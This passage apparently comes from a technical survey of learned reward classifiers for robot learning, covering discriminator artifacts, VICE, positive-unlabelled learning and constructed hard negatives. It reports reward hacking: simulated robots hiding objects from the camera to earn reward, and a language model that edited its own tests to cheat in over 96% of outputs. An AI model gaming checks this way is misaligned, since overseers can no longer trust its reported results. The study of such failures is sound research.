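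ReTVL's advantage in the last two columns is partly expected, because it trained on the same kind of comparison. The effect on policies is more independent evidence. Qin and colleagues used the estimates to decide how strongly a policy should imitate each part of 680 demonstrations of mixed quality. The policies succeeded in 80% of trials with ReTVL's weights, 63% with RECAP-Value's and 41% when every part counted equally. On test recordings, ReTVL gave actions that annotators had marked as bad an average weight of 0.11, while RECAP-Value gave them 0.54.

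They also tried subtracting some progress from the labels around each retry. The model trained on those labels preferred the state before the mistake in only 48.6% of comparisons, so the paired comparisons seem to matter, not just knowing where the retries are.

ReTVL does not adjust its labels for ordinary hesitation, so the label keeps rising with t/T during a pause unless the pause falls near a marked retry. The method also assumes that a correction works, which is wrong when an operator tries three times and makes things worse each time. The policies imitated existing demonstrations, so they could not explore and find behaviour that ReTVL overrates.

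### Penalising a habit that only some demonstrators have

Marking retries requires someone to recognise the mistakes, but another approach needs only a record of who made each demonstration. If one operator taps the slot before inserting the card and another never does, tapping is probably not part of the task.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann use this idea to regularise a GAIL discriminator. Their method treats each source of data as a separate setting e. Let f be the discriminator's log-odds, and let L_e be its loss on setting e. The discriminator minimises

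Σ_e [ L_e(f) + λ (dL_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The multiplier w stays fixed at 1 and serves only to test whether a larger or smaller output would suit one setting better. If it would, the slope with respect to w isn't zero, and the discriminator's loss includes a penalty scaled by λ.

An example with invented frequencies shows how this affects a habit. Suppose 10% of the policy's attempts include a tap on the slot, and two operators contribute the same number of demonstrations. The discriminator has no other information and first trains on the pooled data without a penalty.

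| Operator A taps | Operator B taps | Odds given to a tap | Slope for A | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5 | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, a larger output would fit A's demonstrations better, where tapping is a strong clue, and a smaller one would fit B's, where it is no clue. The discriminator can avoid the resulting penalty by ignoring the tap. In the second row, the same output is ideal for both operators, so there is no penalty and the discriminator keeps rewarding the tap.

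Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, derive a more direct form of the penalty for a reward that is a weighted sum of features φ:

‖ average of φ for demonstrator e − average of φ under the learned model ‖².

The two averages can be equal for every demonstrator only if the demonstrators agree with one another. The paper's stated aim is to recover the experts' agreed intentions, but the method can't distinguish an intention from a habit that everyone shares. Five operators who use the same joystick may all overshoot the slot, and comparing them wouldn't reveal that the joystick is the cause. Adding a sixth operator would help only if she used different equipment.

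The penalty can also suppress useful techniques. If only the most skilled operator knows how to rock the card gently into place, that technique varies between settings just as a bad habit does.

The experimental results are encouraging but provide little evidence about human habits. Ovinnikov and Buhmann first tested a navigation task in which each expert passed through a different intermediate point on the way to the goal. With one discriminator update per round, the best penalised version of GAIL scored −22,836, compared with −26,703 without the penalty (higher is better). With two updates, the best penalised version did worse, scoring −27,169 compared with −22,320 without the penalty. These figures are mixed, although the paper describes the benefit as consistent.

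On simulated locomotion, the penalty raised GAIL's average score from 2,163 to 4,291 for a four-legged robot and from 942 to 2,353 for a running one. Gains on the other two robots were smaller, and scores varied widely between runs. The variety in these tests apparently came from successive versions of the policy rather than from demonstrators with different styles.

In their 2024 paper, Ovinnikov and colleagues test the reward itself. In a small grid world, the experts took three different paths to the same goal, one much more often than the others. The reward learned without the penalty overfitted to the recorded paths, while the reward learned with it accounted for the alternatives. In the locomotion tests, they learned a reward, froze it, and trained a new policy on it after altering the robot's mass, joints, motors or contact with the ground. When they changed the mass by various amounts,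 the penalty helped on three of five robots and did no harm on the other two. They chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, which favours the method. They made the demonstrations differ by adding random noise to the expert's actions. Noise has no consistent style, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would keep a real operator's tap out of the reward.

### When the habit is worth keeping

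All these methods try to remove a demonstrator's manner, but sometimes the user wants it. An animator may care more about whether a character walks like a person than whether it crosses the room. A programmer usually prefers a small repair to a complete rewrite, even if both pass the tests.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train language models to imitate style without giving up correctness. An automatic check first decides whether an output y answers the prompt x correctly. A discriminator D then estimates the probability that the output came from the demonstrations. The reward is

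R = 1[y passes the check] × D(φ(y), x),

where φ selects the features that the discriminator receives. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. A correct answer that the discriminator can't distinguish from a demonstration earns 0.5, while a correct answer in an obviously artificial style earns close to nothing. The average reward is the share of outputs that pass multiplied by the average D among those outputs.

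On a set of Python programs with errors, a reward that combined tests with a discriminator raised the share of successful repairs from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as human programmers' edits. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy but led the model to rewrite programs from scratch, despite an instruction not to. Training on the discriminator alone produced small edits without improving accuracy. The discriminator learned edit size, which is visible in every demonstration, much more readily than correctness, which is only implicit. This suggests that a discriminator trained on robot demonstrations may learn an operator's pace sooner than the precision that makes an insertion work.

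The result was similar for stories. The check was another language model, which compared each story with a human one. Training on the combined reward raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different, stronger model. Training on the check's preferences alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

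The choice of φ largely determined what the model imitated. When the discriminator received the full text of the stories, it relied heavily on their length. The length of the model's stories then swung widely during training, and the judge's reward was lower. When the discriminator received short summaries of plot, style and tone instead, training was more stable and the judge's reward was higher. The reason, by the density-ratio argument, is that a discriminator can reward only differences that φ(y) preserves. Someone still has to decide which differences to preserve, because the discriminator can reward an unwanted habit as readily as a good one if it appears in the summary.

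The third task tested the effect of flawed demonstrations. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return a program along with its test, which it could change to cheat. Another model, o4-mini, supplied the demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. Training on the test result alone led to cheating in more than 96% of outputs. Adding a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour didn't prevent this, probably because a cheating answer can reuse most of the same words. With the discriminator, cheating fell to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

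That is less cheating than exact matching would produce. If the policy cheats in 1% of its passing outputs and the demonstrations in 10%, an ideal discriminator scores a cheating answer 0.91 and an honest one 0.48. Cheating should therefore increase until it is at least as common as in the demonstrations. Damani and colleagues observed a brief rise in cheating around step 30 of training, and suggest that the discriminator then learned to treat cheating as a sign that the policy had written the answer. This would explain a fall back towards 10% but not a fall to 1%. Perhaps the policy cheated in a different style from o4-mini, so the discriminator could reject one kind of cheating while accepting the other. If so, demonstrations that cheated in the same way as the policy might not have kept the rate so low.

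## Can the policy's own attempts serve as negative examples?

A policy can exploit a frozen reward model by reaching states that the training set doesn't cover. Xu and Denil (2019) observed this in simulation in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*. They trained reward models on images labelled with the true reward, froze them, and trained policies on their predictions. One policy held a walking pose without moving. A robot arm dropped the object it was supposed to lift, but still got a high reward because its gripper was outside the camera's view. Another arm, which was supposed to stack cubes, blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

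VICE counters this by adding every state the policy visits to the negative examples and retraining the classifier after each round. But as the policy improves, some of its attempts succeed, and the classifier then trains on real successes labelled as failures. The harm from these false negatives depends largely on whether the policy's successes look like the reference ones.

### Retraining on the states the policy visits

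*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh et al., 2018) introduced VICE, which uses the classifier's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), as the policy's reward.

They compared VICE with a frozen classifier, trained once on equal numbers of success states and states visited by a random policy. A simulated four-legged robot that started 3 metres from its goal finished an average of 2.71 metres away with the frozen classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. When a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target, the final distances were 0.25 with the frozen classifier and 0.09 with VICE. The frozen classifier came closer to matching VICE in a small maze, where the distances were 0.35 and 0.20.

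On the first two tasks, VICE also did better than training with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned score, which guides the policy before it first reaches the goal. The success examples presumably came from the same simulators as the policy's attempts, so these tests show that VICE prevents exploitation but don't show how it handles a recording artifact.

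### Why a real success should score at least one half

According to Stanford's *Learning Rewards* lecture slides, a classifier trained with false negatives will still output at least 0.5 for a successful state if each training batch contains equal numbers of positives and negatives. This follows from the formula for the ideal discriminator.

Let q(x) be the density of the reference successes and f(x) the density of the policy's failures. Suppose a share a of the negatives are really successes, and that they look like the reference successes and occur in the same proportions. The density of the negatives is then

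a q(x) + (1 − a) f(x).

If no failure looks like a success, f(x) is zero at every successful state, so the ideal output there is

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + a q(x)) = 1 / (1 + a).

Since a can't exceed 1, the output for a success can't fall below 0.5. At a failed state, q(x) is zero, and so is the output. If the training set has k > 1 negatives for every positive, the output for a success becomes 1/(1 + ka), which can fall below 0.5.

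| Share of successes among the negatives | Score of a success, equal numbers | Score of a success, five negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

In all these cases a success still scores above a failure, so the policy earns more reward by succeeding. A fixed threshold is less safe. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a threshold of 0.85 would reject every success once successes made up more than about 18% of the negatives.

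The share a is measured over states, not attempts, so it can stay low even when every attempt succeeds. If the robot reaches the goal 20 steps before the end of each 200-step attempt, only 10% of the states are successes. Many systems also draw their negatives from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that still contains the policy's early failures. Both effects keep the share low and the score of a success high.

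The bound also depends on equal proportions. Suppose a bookshelf has two free slots and the reference images use each equally often, but the robot always uses the left one. If all the negatives are successes, a book in the left slot scores 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, while a book in the right slot scores 1. Both placements are correct, but the classifier gives a higher score to the one the robot never uses.

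### When the policy's successes look different

The bound fails badly if the policy's successes and the reference successes come from different recording conditions. Return to the two cameras from the earlier example. Camera B recorded 1% of the reference successes and 90% of the policy's attempts, and camera A recorded the rest. To isolate the effect of the camera, suppose that every image now shows clearly whether the card is in its slot. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the ideal score for a success on camera B is

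0.01 / (0.01 + 0.9a).

| Share of successes among the negatives | Success on camera A | Success on camera B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.91 | 0.01 |

As the policy improves, its successes on camera B score lower. GAIL's reward for such a success falls from 0.75 in the first row to 0.02 in the third. If camera B had recorded no reference successes, the score would be zero from the policy's first success on.

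Adding the policy's attempts as negatives can therefore remove an artifact or create one. Suppose the robot practises under the engineer's desk lamp and exploits her original classifier by holding the card in the air. VICE adds those images as negatives, so the lamp appears in both the success examples and the negatives and no longer indicates success.

Suppose she has already corrected her data by photographing both successes and failures under the lamp, but the robot practises in daylight. VICE adds thousands of daylight images to the negatives and none to the positives, so the classifier can again separate the two sets by their lighting. Each successful insertion in daylight makes this worse by training the classifier to treat even a seated card as a negative in that light. She could avoid the problem by photographing the reference successes in the robot's practice conditions, or by adding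 some of the robot's own successes to the positives.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

Singh and colleagues found a way to add the robot's own successes to the training data with little work from the user. At fixed intervals, the user labels one image from the robot's recent experience as a success or a failure. The system picks the image with the highest classifier score since the previous label. Picking the images on which the classifier was least certain worked less well. The policy is trained to get high scores, so the errors it exploits are failures with high scores, and labeling uncertain images is unlikely to reveal them.

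They combined these questions with a version of VICE that draws its negatives from the replay buffer. If the user confirms that an image shows success, it joins the positives. If not, nothing changes, because every visited state is already a negative. They also trained the classifier on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions, a technique called mixup. A blend of 70% success and 30% failure gets the label 0.7. Training on these blends makes the score change more smoothly between success and failure.

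The user supplied 80 images of success for each of three tasks on a real robot, then answered 25 questions about pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 about draping a cloth over a box and 75 about placing a book on a shelf. Training took 1.5 to 4 hours per task. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

| Task | Frozen classifier | VICE alone | Questions alone | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
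| Push a mug | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Place a book | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 10 trials, so 60% and 100% differ by only four trials, but the frozen classifier failed on every task. The combination also needed far fewer examples than the original VICE experiments, in which Fu and colleagues used 10,000 success states to train the pushing robot.

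The experiments didn't deliberately vary recording conditions, but the density-ratio formula shows how the questions could help. Suppose all 80 reference images show the lamp, the robot practises in daylight, and the user confirms 20 daylight successes. Daylight images then make up 20% of the positives. If half the negatives are successes, a daylight success scores

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29,

compared with zero before. The score remains below 0.5 because the confirmed images, and others like them, are still among the negatives.

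The rule for choosing questions is also better at finding false successes than false failures. If the classifier gives a real success a low score because of the light, and some failure scores higher, the user is asked about the failure. The user isn't asked about the success until it becomes the highest-scoring image of its interval.

### Treating the attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil propose a solution that requires no questions. They argue that a classifier should treat the policy's attempts as unlabelled, because they are a mixture of successes and failures. Positive-unlabelled learning, an established method, can train a classifier from positive examples and such a mixture if someone supplies η, the share of positives in the mixture.

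Let R₁ be the average loss on a set of states if they are all labelled successes, and R₀ the average loss if they are all labelled failures. The classifier minimises

η R₁(demonstrations) + max( −β, R₀(attempts) − η R₀(demonstrations) ).

The subtraction removes the penalty due to successes hidden among the attempts. Suppose half the attempts are successes, η is 0.5, and the classifier gives successes a score of 0.9 and failures a score of 0.1. Labelling a success as a failure then gives a loss of 2.30, and labelling a failure correctly gives a loss of 0.11. The average loss over the attempts is 1.20. Subtracting half of 2.30 leaves 0.05, which is the failures' contribution to that average.

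In theory the difference can't be negative, because it estimates the loss on real failures, but a large network can make it negative by memorising the demonstrations. The limit −β, where β is zero or a small positive number, prevents the network from lowering its training loss this way. When the difference falls below the limit, the training algorithm reverses the update.

If we ignore that limit, the ideal output under this loss is η p_E(x)/p_A(x), capped at 1, where p_E and p_A are the densities of the demonstrations and the attempts. If η is too low, successes score too low. For example, when 80% of the attempts are successes but η is only 0.2, a success scores 0.25 instead of 1. If η is too high, ambiguous images score too high. Suppose the policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the gripper hides the slot equally often in demonstrations and attempts. An image of the hidden slot should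 score 0.1, but with η at 0.9 it scores 0.9.

Xu and Denil observed both errors when they trained a simulated arm to lift a banana-shaped object. When η was low, the classifier rated held-out demonstrations as failures along with the real failures, and when η was high, it rated everything as a success. With η at 0.5, it classified both sets correctly and produced the best policy.

They kept η fixed throughout training, which they acknowledge isn't strictly correct because the true share of successes rises as the policy improves. By the end of training, the classifier rated a fraction of the policy's states close to η as successes. That is weak evidence that η was right, because the loss itself pushes the classifier toward rating about that share as successes.

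The policies learned from 50 demonstrations per task, or 200 for stacking cubes, all produced by a trained agent. On a simple walking task, ordinary GAIL did as well as the positive-unlabelled version. On lifting, GAIL learned only with data augmentation, and even then more slowly and less well than the positive-unlabelled version, which came close to the demonstrator's performance. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The positive-unlabelled version did much better but didn't match the demonstrator.

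The researchers also tracked the scores of demonstrations that the discriminators hadn't trained on. During the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator rated fewer and fewer of these as successes, though it kept accepting the ones in its training set. The positive-unlabelled discriminator accepted both throughout.

The same loss can make a frozen reward model safer by training a second classifier to recognise states like those in the reward model's training set. The policy gets the predicted reward only in those states. When the lifting robot moved its gripper out of view, this check removed the reward. On lifting and stacking, policies trained with the check performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

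### Does leaving attempts unlabelled remove an artifact?

Xu and Denil made the two sets visibly different by giving the irrelevant objects on the table one shape in the demonstrations and another in the policy's attempts. The positive-unlabelled methods did better than their counterparts that treated attempts as negatives. The lifting policy stayed close to optimal with the checked reward model.

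This is encouraging, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The method assumes that the successes hidden among the attempts look like the demonstrations. If the objects' shapes completely separate the demonstrations from the attempts, p_E is zero for everything the policy does, and the ideal output is zero for any η. In practice, a discriminator that separates them perfectly makes the second term of the loss negative, and the reversed update then raises the scores of some of the policy's states.

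The loss doesn't determine which of those states should score higher. Xu and Denil say this depends on which patterns the network learns most easily. In their test, the network evidently scored the successful lifts higher, but one that learns shadows or colours more easily might give higher scores to other states.

### How much do false negatives cost?

Researchers can measure the damage directly if they know which attempts succeeded. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues did this in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), using BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions. They trained GAIL as usual, then again with the agent's successes removed from the negatives. They used the simulator's true reward only for this filtering, so the agent learned from the discriminator's score in both cases.

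The next table gives the agent's success rate at going to a named object. The largest set of demonstrations was just big enough for behavioural cloning to succeed in 99% of episodes.

| Number of demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | GAIL with successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 |
| About 16,000 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 |
| 125,000 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 |

This result is compatible with the bound of one half, which implies that false negatives should lower the score of a success without making it useless. The bound assumes an unlimited supply of demonstrations, but a real discriminator can memorise a limited set. Memorising 2,000 demonstrations is easier than memorising 125,000, which fits the finding that the drop in performance caused by false negatives shrank from 47 percentage points to 1 as the number of demonstrations grew.

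Removing successes requires a reliable way to recognise them, which a robot without a reward function lacks. Earlier workarounds, such as TRAIL's adaptive stopping, relied on the discriminator's own score. Żołna and colleagues instead used the written instructions to make negatives that were very unlikely to be successes. If the agent had gone to a yellow key as instructed, they paired the recording with a different instruction, such as "go to the red ball", so that the same behaviour counted as a failure.

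This trick can fail when the false instruction mentions an object that isn't in the scene, because the discriminator can then reject the pair from the first image, whatever the agent does. To compensate, they trained a second discriminator to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones and averaged the two rewards. With the smallest sets of demonstrations, agents trained on this average succeeded in 98.9% of episodes on the task in the table. On a harder task, putting one object next to another, they reached 98.2%, compared with 26.9% for ordinary GAIL and 66.7% for GAIL with successes removed.

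A variant of the method is more relevant to recording artifacts because it applies the false instructions to the expert's demonstrations instead of the agent's attempts. The positives and negatives then come from the same recordings, so the classifier can't use differences in camera or lighting to tell them apart. With the second discriminator included, this variant scored 99.4% on the first task and 96.9% on the harder one, again with the smallest sets.

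However, neither discriminator in this variant trains on the agent's attempts, so the agent can again exploit the reward. Without the second discriminator, the variant's success rate on the harder task was 53.1% even with the largest set of demonstrations, and the researchers suspect that the agent had exploited the reward. They also did not test a difference in recording conditions, which a grid world hardly allows. Such a discriminator could still score images from a new camera position badly, because all its training images come from the old position.

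### From 26% to 62% on a real robot

VICE can work on a physical robot for many hours with little supervision. In *Self-Improving Robots* (Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), a robot learning to hang a cloth on a hook succeeded 26% of the time when it imitated demonstrations directly and 62% of the time after reinforcement learning with a learned classifier. The robot practised each of the paper's tasks for 10 to 30 hours, using one policy to do the task and another to undo it.

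| Task | Imitation | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube from familiar positions | 85% | 100% |
| Lift a cube from new positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hang a cloth | 26% | 62% |
| Cover a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Insert a soft peg | 4% | 52% |

Each rate comes from 50 trials of the best version of the policy saved during training. The comparison shows the benefit of the whole system, including the extra practice, not just the classifier. For example, practice let the robot learn from starting positions that the demonstrations didn't cover, and it learned to try again after a failed grasp. In separate simulated tests, replacing the true reward with the learned one reduced performance only slightly.

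Several design choices limit what the classifier can use to recognise a demonstration. Sharma and colleagues took the positives from the last 20 frames of each of 50 demonstrations and trained on batches of 256 positives and 256 negatives, which satisfies the condition for the bound of one half. They left out the actions because a person with a game controller and a neural network with a processing delay move the arm differently even when both do well. The classifier for the main task also received no joint readings and used only the robot's wrist camera, although the policy had a second camera.

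They updated the classifier only once every 1,000 steps, because telling the two sets apart is easier than learning the task. They also used mixup, random crops and a limit on how sharply the network's output can change. These measures reduce overfitting, but they didn't report how much each one contributed on the real robot. The demonstrations and practice took place in the same setup, which kept the recording conditions similar.

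### Retraining or freezing in recent systems

Not all later systems retrain their reward models. *SERL* includes VICE but lists a plain binary classifier for the two experiments that used a learned reward. The 2026 examples are also split, and there are too few to show which practice is more common.

The clearest evidence for retraining comes from *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). Its method alternates between adapting the reward model to new rollouts and training the policy. On real manipulation tasks, this improved success by 8 to 12% compared with keeping the reward model fixed, with equal amounts of data and policy training. The advantage was clearest under unfamiliar conditions. The researchers attribute this advantage to the new behaviours and kinds of failure that appear as the policy changes.

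Retraining isn't always possible, because new rollouts don't come with reliable labels. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) deals with robots that must adapt when they can't observe their true reward. Its method updates a learned model of how the robot moves but freezes the reward predictor. It also freezes the image encoder, so that the learned features keep their meaning. The reward predictor is part of a larger model and not a success classifier, but the lack of labels affects both.

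*Dream to Remember* (2026) reuses success classifiers from an earlier system, DiWA, without retraining them. On the real robot, each task's classifier learned from the same demonstrations as the initial policy. This saves data, but a habit in those demonstrations could affect both the policy's initial behaviour and the reward used to improve it.

*Physical Canvas* (2026) also keeps its reward model fixed. It trains the policy inside a learned simulator, starting several attempts from the same real observation and comparing their rewards only with one another. If the lighting in that observation adds the same amount to every attempt's reward, the comparison cancels it. An artifact that affects some attempts more than others, such as a gripper that blocks the view, would still distort the comparison.

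A frozen reward model also has to work when conditions change after training. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reused trained reward models after changing the objects' position, the camera viewpoint or the object itself. Policies trained with the paper's own model, FLORA, reached high success rates in all three cases, while the older reward models failed. Retraining those older models with the policy's attempts as negatives would probably not have solved the viewpoint problem, because every image from the new viewpoint, including the successes, would have been a negative unless someone had also supplied positives from there.

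## How are hard negative examples found or made?

Retraining on the policy's attempts means waiting for the policy to fail. An engineer can also stage failures or make them by altering recordings of successes. Either way, a negative example removes a shortcut only if it has the same artifact as the positives and a different task outcome. A loose memory card photographed under the same evening lamp as the successes meets both conditions. A card photographed in morning daylight, a millimetre short of its seat, looks much more like a success, but the classifier can still reject it by the light alone.

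Suppose the engineer takes equal numbers of positives and negatives, with every positive but only a share h of the negatives under the lamp. As in the two-camera example, the visible cue for a seated card appears in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, regardless of the light. Under the lamp, the ideal odds of success are then 0.9/(0.1h) with the cue and 0.1/(0.9h) without it.

| Share of negatives under the lamp | Score with the cue | Score without the cue |
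|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If 1% of the negatives show the lamp, a card without the cue would still pass the threshold of 0.85 that *PAKT* uses. A share of about 2% brings the card's score just below the threshold, but the lamp stops raising the score only when all the negatives show it too. Recognising a seated card in daylight still requires positives taken in daylight.

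### Staging near misses by hand

Luo and colleagues typically used 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, taken from about ten attempts by a human operator that each lasted roughly ten seconds. Each attempt would supply about 20 positive images, many of them nearly identical, so the 200 positives probably show only about ten different insertions. Collecting the examples usually took five minutes, and the researchers could record more if the classifier accepted failures or rejected successes.

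*PAKT* uses more data, about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The operator steers the robot through short attempts and holds down a button while the task counts as done. Frames recorded while the button is down become positives, and the rest become negatives. Both sets therefore come from the same attempts, with the same cameras, lighting and background. The operator deliberately includes near misses, such as a part that is partly inserted or sits unevenly, or a memory card touching the wrong slot.

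These near misses may also remove a correlation between sharp images and success that the button would otherwise create. An operator probably keeps the arm still once the card is in, so most positives would be sharp, while many negatives would show a moving arm. The cameras sit on the robot's wrist and expose each image for 40 milliseconds. At 5 centimetres per second, the arm moves 2 millimetres in that time, which may be enough to blur the slot. If the operator also holds the arm still at a half-finished insertion, the negatives will include sharp images too.

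*PAKT* credits the near misses with reducing false successes. Its policies inserted the memory card in 98% of evaluation attempts, averaged over five training runs, so the classifier was evidently good enough to learn from. But the paper doesn't compare classifiers trained with and without the near misses, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the video

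Staging failures is quick for one task but laborious for hundreds, and the large robot datasets contain mostly successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) turns successes into failures by changing the instruction paired with the video. A vision-language model first describes the video in detail. A language model then proposes other instructions that the video satisfies only partly or not at all. A final automatic check rejects any instruction that doesn't fit the scene or the assigned grade.

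The grades run from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement of the task. Suppose a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. The video gets partial credit for the instruction "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, but no credit for "clean the pot on the stove".

The density ratio shows why this method holds the recording conditions fixed. If x is the video and g the instruction, the ratio for a pair is

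p₊(x, g) / p₋(x, g) = [ p₊(x) / p₋(x) ] × [ p₊(g | x) / p₋(g | x) ],

where p₊ describes the positives and p₋ the negatives. If every video makes up the same share of both sets, the first factor is 1. The camera, lighting, robot and background all belong to x, so they can't raise or lower the score by themselves. Only the fit between instruction and video remains. The false instructions in the BabyAI experiments worked the same way when Żołna and colleagues applied them to demonstrations.

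The balance can fail if the automatic check rejects most of the false instructions for one robot's videos. Most of that robot's examples are then positives, so its appearance predicts success again. The wording of an instruction can also reveal whether it is true, because language models wrote the false instructions and people wrote most of the true ones. Lee and colleagues had a language model correct the spelling and grammar of the original instructions, so a typing error such as "palce dishes in the dish rack" no longer marks an instruction as true, but subtler differences in phrasing may remain.

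Relabelling a video with a false instruction also has limits as a way to make negative examples. Liang and colleagues point out that when a robot puts an object in the wrong place, the instruction stays the same and one relation in the scene changes. Relabelling changes the instruction and keeps the video, so a model trained on these examples may learn which task a video shows without learning how that task goes wrong.

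### Cutting a success short

Lee and colleagues therefore also made negatives by cutting videos short and keeping their instructions. If the engineer cut one of her videos short, it might end with the card in the air under the lamp, which is the false success that her first classifier rewarded.

A clip can still differ from a whole recording in irrelevant ways. The arm is often moving when a clip ends, whereas a demonstrator usually stops or withdraws the arm after finishing, so a model could learn to treat a resting arm as a sign of success. Clips are also shorter, but *Robometer* samples eight frames from every video, which prevents its model from using length as a clue.

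*Robometer* also takes negatives from within its demonstrations, labeling the last frame of each 1 for success and all earlier frames 0. Operators sometimes keep recording after they finish, so some frames labeled 0 would show a completed task. The researchers therefore examined ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

To measure what each kind of negative contributes, Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They used both successes and natural failures from RoboArena, a project in which people grade real attempts by robot policies on one type of robot, and only successes from Open X-Embodiment. The table gives the average distance from the correct grade, so lower is better.

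| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and unaltered successes | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| With false instructions added | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| With false instructions and clips added | 0.845 | 0.806 |

On the full benchmark, the model did worse after training without the constructed negatives than it did before training. Recording conditions may explain this. Without these negatives, every Open X-Embodiment video had the top grade and only RoboArena videos had lower ones, so the appearance of the robot and the room strongly predicted the grade. Adding the negatives, which used false instructions and clips, meant that videos from both sources had low grades as well as high ones.

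The benefit for natural failures is much less clear. Outside RoboArena, all the benchmark's failures came from the same relabelling and clipping methods as the artificial negatives, although people checked each test example. On RoboArena, the artificial negatives changed the error by only about 0.01. The experiment shows that they teach a model to recognise similar failures on many robots, but not that they help with natural failures on robots for which the training set has no natural failures.

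A larger, 8-billion-parameter version of the model supplied rewards for reinforcement learning on a real robot. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, and success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%. With rewards from a person, the policies reached 75% and 90%. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots, they reached 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and the comparison tests the reward model as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the hard negatives contributed.

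### Playing a success backwards

A clipped video stops before the goal, but it never shows the robot undoing its own progress. ReWiND makes such examples by playing part of a successful video backwards. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, give its training loss as

Σ_t [ (r_t − t/T)² + (r_t⁻)² ],

where r_t is the model's estimate at frame t of a normal video with T frames and r_t⁻ is its estimate for the altered video. The second term pushes every estimate for the altered video towards zero.

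*Robometer* uses gentler targets for videos that it partly or fully reverses. From a 100-frame demonstration, it might take frames 20 to 80 as the better version. The worse version would play those frames and then run back from 80 to 50, or play the whole segment in reverse. The progress target falls as the video moves backwards, and the model also learns to prefer the forward version.

A reversed video contains the same images as the original, so a model can't tell them apart by the camera, lighting or objects, but it can by the direction of time. In the reversed video, a dropped card rises into the gripper and spilled water returns to the cup. As Liang and colleagues note, a real setback unfolds forwards in time. A model that receives a sequence of frames could therefore learn to penalise impossible movement and still miss a card that falls normally.

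### Comparing successes with ungraded failures

Real failures don't have this fault, but they are hard to label with progress, because a robot may advance, slip back and advance again. *Robometer* therefore pairs a failed attempt with a successful demonstration of the same instruction and trains the model to pick the better one, which requires no progress label for the failure. The loss is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the demonstration being better.

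When both videos in a pair come from the same robot and camera, the robot and camera don't reveal which video shows a success. But the failures in the training set came from automated policy runs and failure-detection datasets, while many of the successes came from human demonstrators. If a pair combines one of these failures with a human demonstration, the model could recognise the demonstration by its camera or by the way a person moves the arm.

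Another kind of pair combines videos of different tasks. The training software picks one of the two instructions at random. The video that matches it is labeled as the better one, and the other gets a progress target of zero at every frame. Each video is equally likely to match, so the labels don't favor any camera or background overall. These pairs target the kind of wrong-object error that became more common during policy training in *CriticHack*.

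The model can still learn to associate words with places, though. If only one dataset in the collection contains a towel, the model can match the word "towel" to the look of that laboratory, regardless of what the robot did. False instructions written for the scene in the video avoid this better because they, like the true instruction, mention objects that are there.

Averaged over its tests, *Robometer* ranked attempts 14% better than earlier models, by rank correlation, and separated successes from suboptimal attempts 32% better. The researchers report that comparisons helped even when the model trained only on expert demonstrations, and that adding ungraded failures helped further. In policy-learning experiments, success rates were 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative, but these figures compare complete systems.

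### Made negatives against natural failures

Liang and colleagues tested RoboReward and Robometer on 1,117 videos of real attempts, in which the failures arose naturally. They compared moments one second apart to check whether a model's score fell when the task's state got worse. The table also includes two models for comparison: VLAC-Cut, which was trained on attempts containing failures, setbacks and recoveries, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that compared pairs of frames.

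| Model | Share of setbacks detected | Share of predicted setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 27% | 28% |
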